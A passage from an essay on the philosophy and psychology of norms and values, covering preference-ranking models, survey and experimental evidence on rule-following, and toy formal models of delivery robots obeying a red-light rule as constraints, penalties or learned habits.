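A more general objection is that a ranking of outcomes leaves out too much to represent a value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) points out that preferences can reflect anything that affects a choice, including addiction, fashion and social pressure. If someone puts career before relationships, the ranking looks the same whether the person is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. Economists have tried to fix this by excluding choices made under addiction or by correcting for bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what to exclude already requires an idea of what is good for people, which the ranking does not supply.

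They also object that rankings leave out people's reasons for their values. People value honesty because it enables trust, and health in order to be there for their children. Some values also depend on others. Integrity, for example, may require both honesty and courage. A group that ranks free speech above content moderation could appeal to the search for truth, and a group that ranks them the other way round could appeal to dignity and safety. The rankings alone omit these arguments, so the disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

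Edelman and colleagues prefer "thick" models, which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another. One existing method treats a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that is not merely a means to something else. A language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks them to reflect on what they would attend to, such as whether the reply is kind or supportive, rather than which advice they prefer. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

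A defender of the preferred-states view can concede much of this. Rankings that researchers infer from behaviour alone mix values with cravings, but Schwartz asks people directly what guides their lives, and the definition excludes passing wants. Scoring each value separately also preserves some of the reasons. The glass carrier's total of 0.88 for waiting consists of 0.70 from safety and 0.18 from punctuality, so it waits mainly for safety. When one thing matters as a means to another, the agent's predictions can include the link, for example that lies lead to states with less trust.

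New situations are harder for someone who defends the view that a value is a preference over states. Suppose one robot gives collisions a low score because they break parcels, and another because they injure people. While both carry parcels through crowded lanes, their rankings may be identical. When they return empty, only the second still has a reason to avoid collisions. A complete ranking would show this difference because it would include collisions without parcels, and Edelman and colleagues allow that rankings could encode justifications, given "impractically large state spaces". But nobody writes out a complete ranking. Designers have to fill the gaps by asking why collisions are bad, which they cannot learn from the existing scores. A preference over states therefore describes well enough how a value enters into a choice, but anyone who wants to extend or revise the value also needs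 its reasons.

### How well values predict behaviour

If values motivate people, people with different values should act differently. Miles (2015), in *Using Culture and Identities to Improve Models of Action*, tested this with 47,537 respondents to the European Social Survey in 25 countries. Miles compared respondents' positions on the two main dimensions of the circle with 15 behaviours they reported, from prayer and housework to voting and watching television. In the average country, at least one dimension predicted 59 percent of the behaviours, ranging from 27 percent in Hungary to 87 percent in Germany. Chance alone would produce about 10 percent at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

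The effects were widespread but small. Many were indistinguishable from zero, and some exceeded 0.10. An effect of 0.10 means that people one standard deviation higher on a value dimension differed by a tenth of a standard deviation in their behaviour, which accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variation between people. The effect of self-transcendence on caring for people outside one's household reached 0.18 in one country. For six behaviours, including voting and divorce, the same value dimension had a positive effect in some countries and a negative one in others.

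Even these figures may be too high. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior in Everyday Life?* (2022) warns that surveys often ask about behaviour in general terms, so they may only relate one part of a person's self-image to another. Other problems might make the figures too low. Miles merged ten values into two dimensions, which blurs the effect of any one of them. Skimina and colleagues note that some acts express opposite values in different people. If one person joins a mountain rescue team for the thrill and another joins to keep the valley safe, values motivated both of them, but the effects cancel out in a correlation.

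On average, values have a "weak to moderate" relation to behaviour. Lee, Bardi and colleagues proposed that the relation is stronger among people who consider the value more important, and confirmed this in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (2022). Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found the same pattern when they used Australian adults' values to predict their behaviour one and two years later.

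Correlations cannot show that values cause behaviour, but experiments give some evidence that they do. *Motivated decision-making* (Verplanken and Holland, 2002) found in six studies that reminding people of environmental values led them to choose greener products, but only if those values were central to how they saw themselves. Miles gave 907 people ten raffle tickets each and let them pass any number to a stranger. Some had to remember a random eight-digit number, which makes it hard to deliberate. In this group, the chance of giving away fewer than five tickets was 44 percent for people who put relatively little weight on the welfare of others and 23 percent for people who put a lot of weight on it. Among those with an easy number to remember, values made little difference. This suggests that values can influence behaviour without deliberation, but the contrast between the two groups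 was no longer statistically significant once Miles weighted the sample to resemble the population.

Some values predict behaviour better than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found strong relations for stimulation and tradition but only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Norms may be part of the reason. If everyone expects politeness, even people who care nothing for conformity will be polite, so their behaviour will not reflect their values. Miles therefore expected values to matter more where norms and laws constrain people less, and found that values predicted a wider range of behaviours in countries with more personal freedom. The estimated trend implies that raising Turkey to Denmark's level of freedom would increase the share of behaviours that values predict there from 46 to 64 percent. The trend is based on 24 countries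 and only just reached statistical significance.

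## Whether norms and values reduce to each other

Miles's comparison of freer and less free countries treats norms and values as separate influences on what people do, but one may reduce to the other, meaning that it can be explained entirely in terms of the other. A norm may be just one more thing an agent values, or a value may be just a rule to bring about certain states.

Philosophers also debate whether one can define words such as "good" using words such as "ought", or the reverse. PhilPapers' *Values and Norms* calls this debate "definitional". The reductions discussed here concern what agents choose and why, not what the words mean.

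### Four differences of form

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew a sharp line between norms and values in a dispute about rights. John Rawls's theory of justice counts basic rights among the "primary goods", which people may need whatever their plans in life. Habermas (1998), in *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason*, objects that rights are not possessions, like money. They regulate how people treat one another, and people enjoy them only by exercising them. In Habermas's view, Rawls had confused norms with values, which differ in four ways:

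- People comply with a norm by doing what it requires, but realise a value by pursuing an end.
- A norm is either valid or invalid, so one can only say yes or no to it. One can agree more or less strongly that something is valuable.
- A norm binds everyone it addresses, without exception. A value expresses what is good for a particular group or person.
- Norms for the same people must not contradict one another. Values compete for priority, and their order can shift.

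The red-light rule fits most of this list. A robot that stops a metre past the line has broken the rule, even if its intentions were good. "Without exception" fits less well, because the park could exempt robots carrying urgent medicine and still have a rule. Habermas is thinking of norms that are presented as equally good for everyone they apply to, and many social norms, such as dress codes, are not presented that way.

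In *How to Distinguish Norms from Values*, Fassio argues that norms don't come in degrees as values do. A law against killing is more important than one against crossing the street in the wrong place, but killing is not therefore "more forbidden". Fassio examines nine proposed differences between norms and values and finds that none is enough by itself to distinguish them. He traces the plausible ones to the fact that norms have addressees, whom they are supposed to guide. An addressee usually either does the required act or does not, so the verdict is yes or no. It also makes no sense to require the impossible of anyone. Values have no addressees, so something can be good even if nobody can bring it about, such as a world without earthquakes.

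The philosopher Hilary Putnam thinks Habermas separates norms from values too sharply, partly because words such as "cruel" do not split neatly into a neutral description and an attitude. The sociologist Hans Joas keeps the distinction, and in *Values versus Norms* (2001) he agrees that norms restrict people while values attract them. But he rejects Habermas's inference that only norms can be objectively valid and that values stay tied to the people who happen to hold them. In *Value Generalization*, Joas argues that a value can have a particular origin without being valid only for a particular group. An example in the interview *Genesis and Geltung* (Viola and Joas) is Christianity, which began in a corner of the Roman Empire and now inspires people in South Korea.

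Joas thinks people can reason about values, though differently from the way they argue about norms. Someone who defends a norm wants everyone to agree. Someone who explains a value tells stories about the experiences behind it and hopes to make it plausible, much as people can explain why they love a friend without expecting the listener to love that friend too. If Joas is right, we can't tell whether a standard is a norm or a value from how widely it applies. Fairness, a value, may be worth pursuing everywhere, while the red-light rule, a norm, applies only in one business park. His criticism doesn't undermine the contrast engineers have used, which is that norms give a yes-or-no verdict while values are a matter of degree.

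### Constraints and objectives

In Sileno and Zurek's model, a norm is a constraint to satisfy and a value is an objective to maximise. Let v(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s. Let AR, the acceptable region, contain every pair of state and action that the norms allow. The best action in state s is then

a*(s) = arg max v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

where "arg max" means the action that makes v as large as possible. The agent discards whatever lies outside AR and picks the best of what is left.

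Suppose a robot that is running late reaches a red light, and the only other robot is some way off. Using invented scores, stopping gets 1.0 for safety and 0.4 for punctuality, while going gets 0.95 for safety, because of a small risk, and 1.0 for punctuality. With equal weights, stopping is worth 0.70 and going 0.975, so a robot without norms goes. If the park forbids going at red, only stopping is in AR and the robot stops, even though going scores higher.

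A designer could get the same result without a constraint by subtracting a penalty of 0.3 from any act that breaks the rule. Going is then worth 0.675, slightly less than stopping. But the two designs behave differently when the weights change:

| Weight on punctuality | Stop | Go | Go, less the penalty | Robot with the penalty | Robot with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (glass carrier) | 0.82 | 0.965 | 0.665 | Stops | Stops |
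| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.975 | 0.675 | Stops | Stops |
| 0.7 (meal courier) | 0.58 | 0.985 | 0.685 | Goes | Stops |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.995 | 0.695 | Goes | Stops |

If w is the weight on punctuality, going scores 0.65w − 0.05 higher than stopping before any penalty. At a weight of 0.9 the difference is 0.535, which is more than the penalty, so the penalised robot goes. It switches from stopping to going at a weight of about 0.54. The constrained robot stops at every weight, because weights only affect its choice among acceptable acts.

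This is a practical problem for a group because one rule has to apply to many agents. A penalty of 0.3 would stop the glass carrier but not the meal courier. To stop both, the park would need to either know something about their owners' priorities or set a very large penalty.

### Norms as penalties

The argument that norms are really values has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A norm that motivates an agent makes it choose some acts over others.
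2. Any consistent pattern of choice fits some ranking of acts, or of states that include what the agent has done.
3. Any such ranking is a value.
4. So a norm that motivates an agent is one of its values.

The first premise follows from what motivation means for a program. The second is plausible because a designer can add the marker "has run a red light" to a state and give it a low score. Neither premise depends on whether all motivation is ultimately desire.

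The third premise is the weak one. Every value yields a ranking, but a ranking can also come from a craving, a taste or an order. A low score for crossing a certain line under a certain light is also too narrow to be a value, because a value has to hold across many situations. A defender could reply that the value is following rules in general. That is a value, but it guides action only where there are rules, so a robot that valued nothing else would have no reason to do anything in particular in a park without them.

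Piper defends Rawls on a similar issue in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Someone can choose between darning a sock and reading a book without overlooking the differences between them, and Rawls can likewise rank rights alongside other goods without treating them as the same sort of thing. Decision theory can turn anything a person might want into an option to rank, which Piper calls both a blessing and a curse. This helps Rawls but weakens the reduction, because if anything can be ranked, we learn little about what norms are from the fact that they can be ranked too.

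Penalties still have practical advantages, since they can distinguish a small breach from a serious one and the agent only has to compare totals. But a total doesn't show whether the agent broke a norm. When the robot with a weight of 0.9 runs the light, it chooses the option it scores higher, 0.695 against 0.46, even though it violates the park's rule and somebody may blame its owner. To make the robot record the violation, a programmer would have to store it separately from the total, which means representing the norm as well as the penalty.

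### Obligations from a ranking of acts

A subtler way to base norms on preferences does not use penalties. Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, addresses a fault in the standard logic of obligation, which makes anything that logically follows from an obligatory act obligatory too. For example, if you ought to mail a letter, then you ought to mail it or burn it. Hansson avoids such results by ranking acts directly instead of considering what happens in all the ideal outcomes.

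An act can be at least as good as a required act without being required itself. Hansson gives two examples. If you borrow a car, you have to return it, but you don't have to wash it and fill the tank first, even though that would be better. If you have to visit a sick aunt, entering her flat left foot first is just as good as simply visiting her, but it isn't required.

Hansson therefore compares omissions. If p is obligatory, and failing to do q is at least as bad as failing to do p, then q is obligatory as well. With ≥ for "at least as good as", the principle is:

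If O p and ¬p ≥ ¬q, then O q.

Failing to return the car washed is not as bad as failing to return it at all, so washing it stays optional. The principle also implies that anything better than a permitted act is permitted.

Hansson proves that, under some technical assumptions, obligations of this kind always amount to a cutoff on the ranking. An act is obligatory exactly when leaving it undone ranks no higher than the cutoff. The ranking alone does not determine what is obligatory, because one ranking is compatible with many cutoffs.

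With equal weights, stopping at the crossing is worth 0.70 and going is worth 0.975, and an agent that doesn't do one does the other. If the cutoff is below 0.70, neither act is obligatory. If it is between 0.70 and 0.975, going is obligatory, because stopping falls below the cutoff. If it is above 0.975, both are obligatory. The park's rule requires that only stopping be obligatory, and no cutoff produces that result.

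To recover the rule, one would have to rank going below stopping. In this example the only reason to do so is that the park forbids going, so the ranking would depend on the norm it was supposed to explain. This is a problem for any attempt to derive a group's norms from each member's other values, because a norm can forbid what those values favour. It is not an objection to Hansson, who sets aside general rules and norms involving several agents to study one moral appraisal of one situation.

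### Values as rules

The opposite reduction runs as follows:

1. In every state, an agent's values rank the available acts, and at least one act comes out best.
2. A rule can oblige the agent to take a best act in every state.
3. An agent that keeps this rule makes the same choices as one that maximises value.
4. So to have values is to follow a rule.

Sileno and Zurek accept that one can recast values as rules in this way, but only "lossily". How much the agent loses depends on how the designer writes the rule. If the rule is "choose whatever scores best for safety and punctuality", it still refers to the values, and the agent needs both scores and their weights to apply it.

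A designer could instead list one act for each state, such as "if the light is red and the other robot is far off, go". The agent then doesn't need the scores, but it has no second choice if the listed act becomes impossible, and it can't learn. Suppose the robot finds out that its brakes are worn, so going is more dangerous than its designer thought. A robot with equal weights would lower the safety score for going and stop once the score fell below 0.4, while a robot with only the list would still go.

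Either version of the rule also makes every choice except the best one a violation. Stopping at the red light harms nobody, but a robot obliged to maximise its total does wrong by stopping, because stopping has a total of 0.70 and another option has 0.975. Under ordinary values, an act can be good without being the best one available.

A milder rule forbids any act that scores below some threshold. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, the robot may either stop or go, and the rule doesn't favor the better act. A threshold of 0.8 forbids stopping. Thresholds make more sense for a single value. "Never let safety fall below 0.96" forbids going in this example, but allows it at an empty crossing where going is perfectly safe. Sileno and Zurek describe law similarly, as setting minimum levels of value that members of a society must maintain.

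Compliance with a rule is easier to check than adherence to the value it replaces. A camera can record whether a robot stopped at the line, but judging whether the robot gave safety its proper weight requires working out what might have happened. Sileno and Zurek suggest that groups can therefore use norms as signals that let members quickly see who meets the shared requirements.

### Infinite penalties

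Assigning every forbidden act a value of minus infinity seems a simple repair for the first reduction, because no weight on punctuality can then make a robot run the light. For one choice at the crossing, any penalty above 1 produces the same choices as the constraint, since all the totals lie between 0 and 1. But a finite penalty can fail when gains add up. If running one light gained a robot 0.2 on each of its next ten deliveries, the total gain of 2 would outweigh a penalty of 1.5.

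An infinite penalty removes that problem but works badly when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot's brakes fail once in a million stops, sending it over the line at a red light. An agent that weights each outcome by its probability assigns minus infinity to approaching the crossing, since a millionth of minus infinity is still minus infinity. Approaching carefully is then as bad as running the light on purpose. If every option carries some small chance of breaking a norm, every option is worth minus infinity and the robot has no basis for choosing. A constraint also needs a policy on risk, but its designer can set a limit, such as forbidding any approach with more than a one in a thousand chance of crossing the line.

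Another repair is to rank acts in two stages. Acts with fewer violations always rank higher, and the agent's values decide only between acts with the same number of violations. This is a proper preference ordering, and it matches the constraint whenever at least one act breaks no norm. Compliance can still be a value when nothing can outweigh it, since an agent can also put safety strictly ahead of punctuality. The stronger objection is that the first stage consists of yes-or-no verdicts supplied by the group's rules, so the ordering reproduces the effect of norms because it contains them.

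Both reductions can reproduce an agent's choices as long as its weights, scores and options stay fixed. They can fail when the scores change but the rule does not, as at the empty crossing. Matching choices in one set of conditions therefore do not make norms and values the same kind of motivation.

### Conflicting norms

When norms conflict, finite penalties work better than constraints. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the robot at the red light, and the park also forbids robots to block emergency vehicles. Stopping and going are now both forbidden, so AR contains no action for this state and the formula has no solution. Infinite penalties don't help either, because both acts are then worth minus infinity. But with finite penalties of 0.3 for running the light and 0.8 for blocking an ambulance, and with equal weights, going is worth 0.675 and stopping −0.10, so the robot runs the light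 to get out of the way.

Habermas requires norms to cohere, which implies that the park should fix its rules, perhaps by exempting robots that are making way for an ambulance. Sileno and Zurek also treat an empty region as a conflict that somebody has to resolve, and they use values to help decide which norm to override. Competing values don't need to be fixed in this way. Safety and punctuality favour different acts at this red light, but nobody concludes that the owners should give one up.

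Norms can conflict too. Hansson shows that a ranking of acts never guarantees consistent obligations by itself, and at the crossing a high enough cutoff made both acts obligatory. When values conflict and the robot puts punctuality ahead of safety on one trip, it may still have done everything it should. But when two obligations conflict, the robot fails to meet one of them whatever it does, until somebody changes the rules or gives one obligation priority.

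### Recommendations

Recommendations fit neither form neatly. A constraint cannot express the park's recommendation that robots cross slowly on green, and neither can a logic whose only operator means "it is obligatory that". Fassio lists recommendations and advice as apparent exceptions to the principle that norms do not come in degrees, since one can recommend something more or less strongly.

Cutoffs handle this better than a single constraint does. Hansson treats "must" as more stringent than "ought", and "ought" as more stringent than "should", so each can have its own cutoff on the same ranking. Suppose running a red light ranks very low, crossing at full speed on green ranks somewhat higher, and failing to play a tune ranks higher still. The cutoff for "must" can lie between the first two, and the cutoff for "should" can lie between the second and third. The robot then must stop at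 red, should slow down on green, and may play the tune or not.

A designer could instead treat the recommendation as a value by adding 0.1 to the score for crossing slowly. The robot would then slow down unless full speed was otherwise better by more than 0.1. This usually gives sensible behaviour, but it lets any advantage count, including one that the park would never accept as an excuse. In internet standards, SHOULD requires a valid reason for departing from a recommendation, which neither a bonus nor a second cutoff does. To follow such a recommendation properly, an agent needs both a ranking of acts and a rule about which considerations may justify an exception.

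## Why agents follow norms

The rule robot stops at red because its programmer built the park's rule into its decision procedure. People, and programs that can decide whether to obey, may know a rule without acting on it. Kelly's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* gives the example of a basketball fan who knows the professional rule book exhaustively but never plays, and has no motivation to act on its rules. So something besides knowledge has to connect a rule to an agent's conduct.

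### The argument from desire

One answer is that norms move agents only by way of things they already want:

1. An agent acts only to bring about something it wants.
2. A norm is not a want. It is a group's rule, and an agent can know it without wanting anything.
3. So a norm moves an agent only if following it serves something the agent wants, such as approval or escape from punishment.

If this is right, norms are not a separate source of motivation. They only affect which acts bring rewards and penalties.

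The rule robot obeys because of a filter rather than a desire, so the first premise is not true of every possible agent. Whether people have a similar filter is an empirical question.

The first premise also has two readings. In the narrow reading, wants concern what happens to the agent, such as money, comfort or standing, and the premise might well be false. In the wide reading, a want is any state that moves an agent to act, including a wish to do one's duty. This makes the premise close to true by definition, but it also weakens the conclusion, because an agent may simply want to follow the rule. Much of the dispute between Elster and his critics depends on which reading they have in mind.

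### Elster and his critics

The social theorist Jon Elster denies that social norms work through outcomes. In his account, rationality has the form "if you want to achieve Y, do X", while the simplest social norms have the form "do X". Some norms have conditions, but these do not concern the future, as in "if someone has done you a favour, return it".

Van Zetten (1997), in *What's Wrong with Social Norms?*, lists three explanations that Elster rejects. These are that people use norms to justify self-interested acts afterwards, that they obey norms only for fear of punishment, and that the good consequences of obedience explain it. Van Zetten accepts Elster's arguments and gives the example of a duel. Nobody benefits from facing a colleague's pistol over a nasty remark about a book, but someone may have to under a code of honour. Elster (2005) groups norms with emotions as "hot" motivations,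 in contrast to the "cold" errors of reasoning that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied. A duellist may act from anger or shame without working out what the duel will achieve.

In *Norms and Rationality*, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp defends rational-choice theory, which explains behaviour by people's preferences, beliefs and constraints, against Elster. Opp thinks Elster considers only outcomes in the outside world and leaves out the bad conscience people get from breaking an internalised norm and the good one they get from keeping it. Opp quotes the sociologist James Coleman, who described internalisation as acquiring "an internal sanctioning system". Opp also thinks the theory is compatible with people often following norms without thinking. Someone who moves house may compare routes to work, settle on the subway and then take it every morning without calculating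 again, unless the costs change. Opp also points out that Elster allows for compromises between norms and self-interest when they conflict, which looks much like weighing costs and benefits.

The point about compromise is good, since people could hardly compromise between a norm and their interests if norms worked only as absolute commands. The point about conscience is weaker. People feel guilty about breaking a rule because they already care about it, so guilt cannot fully explain why they care. Opp discusses the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's example of a mother who runs into a fire to save her child, and replies that she is better off afterwards than if the child had died. She surely is, but she wants a living child rather than her own relief, since she would hardly settle for a drug that made her indifferent to the death.

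Etzioni also objects that if every motive counts as utility, then whatever people do "reveals" what they wanted and the theory explains nothing. Opp answers that researchers have to measure desires separately from the behaviour those desires are supposed to explain. This avoids the circularity, but a theory this broad can include a desire to follow rules for their own sake, so it no longer supports the claim that norms influence people only through approval or punishment.

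Van Zetten criticises Elster on other grounds, arguing that complying with a norm is rational if good reasons for it are available, even if no one thinks of them at the time. A man who refuses payment for mowing a neighbour's lawn may say only that it isn't done. Later he might ask his family, "Who does he think he is? My employer?" The norm therefore had a purpose, to keep neighbours from becoming employers. This argument defends the man's rationality but doesn't show what motivated him, because a reason can be available without having any effect. Van Zetten also notes that Elster classes traffic rules as conventions, not social norms, so Elster's thesis doesn't apply to stopping at red lights.

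### Complying as an end in itself

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012) dispute the second premise of the argument from desire. They hold that people who have acquired a norm want to comply with it as an ultimate end, apart from anything they might gain. They call this intrinsic motivation. A person can have it and still break the norm for profit. If they are right, a member who internalizes a group's rule also acquires a desire to follow it, though the rule itself is not a desire.

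The economist Robert Frank gives everyday examples of people following norms without an obvious selfish motive, such as tipping at a highway restaurant they will never revisit or not littering on a lonely beach. Sceptics can always invent a hidden selfish motive for these. Elster's reason for taking the sceptics seriously is that farsighted selfish people may cooperate now to build a reputation that benefits them later.

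In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Many people cooperate even when they know they will play only once and stay anonymous, so they can't expect to be rewarded or punished later for their choice. Sripada and Stich conclude that these players are following norms of fairness and reciprocity as ultimate ends.

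However, cooperation also benefits the other player, so someone who valued other people's welfare would cooperate without any norm. The psychologist Daniel Batson's experiments on helping, which Sripada and Stich also cite, don't isolate the effect of norms either. Batson found that people help because they want others to be better off, which is a value. Both sets of experiments are evidence that people aren't motivated only by selfishness, but to show that a *norm* motivates them, we need a case where they follow a rule even though breaking it would harm nobody.

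### A rule that protects nobody

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested whether people follow a rule when doing so costs them money. Their 14,034 participants were mostly Americans working online. In the basic task, a participant moved a circle across a screen to a red light and then on to a finishing line. Everyone started with 20 units of money, worth a dollar, and lost one unit every second. The light took 12 seconds to turn green. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green and that the fastest participants would earn the most. Participants were anonymous, there was no penalty for going early, and nobody else gained or lost anything.

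In an experiment by Gächter and colleagues, 70 percent of people followed a rule to wait at a traffic light, although doing so cost them about half of what they could have earned. In a version where people first had to answer questions about what each choice would earn them, 58 percent waited. To test whether people were just following a habit of stopping at traffic lights, the team replaced the light with a grey area and a cross, and 60 percent still waited for the cross to disappear. Patience doesn't explain the result either, because people also follow rules that don't require waiting. In another team's task, the rule was to put balls in a blue bucket although a yellow one paid more, and 56 percent of 1,138 people in five countries obeyed.

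Even people who are alone can have beliefs about what others do and approve of. To separate out the influence of these beliefs, the experimenters asked new participants whether they would wait if various shares of other people followed the rule, or disapproved of breaking it. Between 22 and 23 percent would wait in every case. Gächter and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound on "intrinsic respect for rules".

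That respect is whatever remains after money, concern for others and expectations are removed. It could still include the internal costs that Opp describes, and people prone to shame followed the rule more often. The narrow argument from desire still looks false for many people, because they comply with no prospect of approval or punishment. The experiment does not show whether they wait for the sake of the rule or to avoid feeling bad.

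### Sanctions

Further experiments added other motives to the basic task one at a time. First, breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Then it also carried a 10 percent chance of losing all earnings from the task, and finally a 90 percent chance.

| What the participants faced | Followed the rule | Would follow it whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 55% | 27% |
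| The rule and a donation at risk | 61% | 39% |
| The same, with a 10% risk of punishment | 62% | 41% |
| The same, with a 90% risk of punishment | 78% | 57% |

With a 10 percent risk of punishment, going early was still profitable on average, and compliance changed almost not at all. A 90 percent risk made waiting more profitable on average and raised compliance by 16 percentage points. Punishment clearly works when it is likely enough, but more than half of the participants had followed the rule without it. In the lower rows, the right-hand column no longer measures respect for the rule, since fear of losing money can also lead people to ignore what others think.

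Someone also has to impose sanctions. Sripada and Stich describe an experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2002) in which 240 people played in groups of four. Each player received 20 units and could keep or invest them in a joint project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. If all four invested everything, each ended up with 32. If one player kept everything while the others invested everything, that player got 44 and the others got 24.

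After each round, players could pay one unit to take three from someone else. A selfish player would never do this, because the groups changed every round and players were anonymous, so any improvement in the offender's behaviour would benefit strangers. Yet over six rounds 84.3 percent of players punished someone at least once, and 34.3 percent did so five times or more. The narrow version of the argument from desire therefore cannot easily apply to everyone in a group that has no paid enforcers. Selfish members may comply because they fear punishment, but this requires other members who are willing to punish at a loss.

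### Expectations

In Bicchieri's account of social norms, people want to follow a norm if they expect others to follow it and to approve of following it. Expecting approval can be a condition for wanting to follow the norm, even if approval is not what the person wants. For example, someone who queues only where others queue may want everyone to be treated fairly and have no interest in being praised for queuing.

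The two expectations usually go together, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, separated them using a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They shifted dictators' expectations about other dictators towards either selfishness or fairness. When the two expectations conflicted, dictators' choices followed what they believed other dictators *did*. What they believed others thought one *ought* to do had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for the first belief. *Do the right thing* applies this finding to places with widespread corruption, where an official who hears everyone condemn bribes but sees everyone take them will probably keep taking them.

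Gächter and colleagues found that the two expectations had more similar effects when they asked about each one separately. The share of participants who would wait rose from 29 to 56 percent as the share of others who followed the rule rose from under a fifth to over four fifths. It rose from 35 to 56 percent as the share of others who disapproved of breaking the rule rose over the same range. One possible reason the effects were closer here is that the design did not set the two expectations against each other, so a participant who heard that most people disapproved of going early could assume that most people waited.

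In a later round, participants could see up to six earlier players as circles moving on the screen. They followed the rule much less often when they saw others break it, but seeing others obey it made little difference. When no other players were visible, 77 percent of participants waited. Seeing only players who obeyed the rule raised this share slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered it by about eight points, and when all six players broke the rule, it fell to 55 percent. Participants who had seen others break the rule also judged breaking it less inappropriate, so what people see others do can change what they think others approve of.

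### Deference to a legitimate source

People may also follow a rule because of who made it. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, whom Opp discusses, describe a "logic of appropriateness" in which people follow rules they see as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate. A driver who defers to the road authority accepts whatever limit it sets, without any opinion about which speed is safer. The Dutch drivers who kept to 120 after the limit rose were not deferring to the road authority in this way.

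In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Lucas Molleman, who worked on the red-light study, says that people act partly from "a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules". The experiments support this only indirectly, because the experimenter set the rule every time. They never tested the same rule from a source that participants distrusted or had no reason to obey. Gächter and colleagues accept that their participants were in a sense obeying the experimenter, but reply that making demands is what rules do. This is a fair defence of the claim that a bare rule has some force, but it is still unknown how much of that force came from the rule and how much from the person who issued it.

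### Internalisation

Kelly distinguishes internalised norms from what he calls incentivised ones. His example of an incentivised norm is a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, followed by a driver who loves speed but fears a ticket. The driver speeds up where there are no police. A driver who has internalised the limit is less sensitive to whether police are present. Internalised norms may also motivate people without deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), research suggests that people may need self-control to *break* an internalised norm, such as keeping promises.

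People acquire norms early. Sripada and Stich cite a comparison of moral norms in Hyde Park, Illinois, and Bhubaneswar, India, in which most of the differences between the two communities were present by age seven. In Opp's model, people learn norms through rewards and punishments, and once a person has strongly internalised a norm, other incentives have less effect. Opp takes this as support for rational-choice theory, but the model separates how a person acquired a norm from why they follow it now. For example, an adult who says "thank you" because of childhood scoldings is not trying to avoid another scolding.

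Kelly distinguishes four views of where the force of an internalised norm comes from:

- The norm borrows it from a basic emotion, such as anger, disgust or shame.
- It can also borrow from other sources, such as children's spontaneous tendency to imitate.
- Emotions and norms both draw on something simpler, a general capacity to feel good or bad.
- The mind has a kind of motivation that belongs to norms alone.

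Kelly does not choose among the four views. The fourth contradicts the argument from desire most directly, but the other three don't support its narrow version either. If disgust keeps someone from eating a forbidden food, they are not refusing it in order to reduce their disgust.

### Internalisation in a learning agent

Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, place the rival explanations of compliance within reinforcement learning, a method by which an agent learns from rewards what its actions are worth. The same framework gives a designer several ways to build internalisation into a robot. Suppose the robot updates its estimate Q of an action's worth by

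Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the reward it has just received and α is how fast it learns, here 0.5. Stopping at red is worth 0, going saves time worth 0.4, and the park fines the robot 1 for going. The numbers are invented.

The robot starts with Q = 0.4 for going, so it goes. With the fine, its reward is −0.6 and Q falls to −0.1, so it now prefers to stop. If the park then abolishes the fine, the robot will keep stopping, because it never goes and so never learns that the fine is gone. From outside, this looks like internalisation. But if the robot goes once, perhaps because its program makes it experiment occasionally, it earns 0.4, Q rises to 0.15, and it runs red lights again.

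In a second design, which follows Coleman's idea, being fined gives the robot a lasting internal penalty of, say, 0.6 for going at red. After the park abolishes the fine, going is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so each time the robot tries it, the result confirms that stopping is better. The robot now stops without any outside reason, but it will run the light if an urgent delivery makes the time saved worth more than 0.6.

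In a third design, the robot moves the rule into its filter after enough fines, and from then on it stops without comparing anything. Only this robot ends up like the rule robot. The second is closer to Opp's rule-follower with a conscience, and the first has just stopped checking. A designer who wants robots to "internalise" the park's rules therefore has to decide whether a good enough reason should still outweigh them.

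### Whether an internalised norm is a value

Some researchers describe internalisation as turning norms into values. Henrich and Ensminger, whom Kelly quotes, write that internalised norms become "ultimate ends, goals, or values in themselves". An internalised norm is like a value in one important way, because the agent needs no outside reward to act on it.

An internalised norm can be narrower than a value. Someone may internalise only "stop at red", which is no more help in a power failure than the rule robot's filter was. An internalised norm may also conflict with what a person values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if norms work partly through automatic processes, they could produce behaviour that a person's will opposes. For example, someone brought up never to question elders may have internalised that norm without endorsing it, and may find it hard to question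 them long after concluding that the norm is a bad one.

Kelly has a separate category, avowed norms, for rules that people consciously choose for themselves, such as writing in a journal for half an hour every day. People endorse these rules from the start but may need effort to keep them, and Kelly thinks they probably depend on different psychological mechanisms from internalised norms. So a person can endorse a rule without having internalised it, as when someone decides to quit smoking but repeatedly relapses.

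Learning a norm can give someone a value. If parents insist on stopping at the kerb, one child may learn only to stop at kerbs, while another may learn to care about not getting hurt. Both children stop at the kerb, but in a car park, which has no kerb, only the second has a reason to look out for cars.

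## How values are used to design and judge norms

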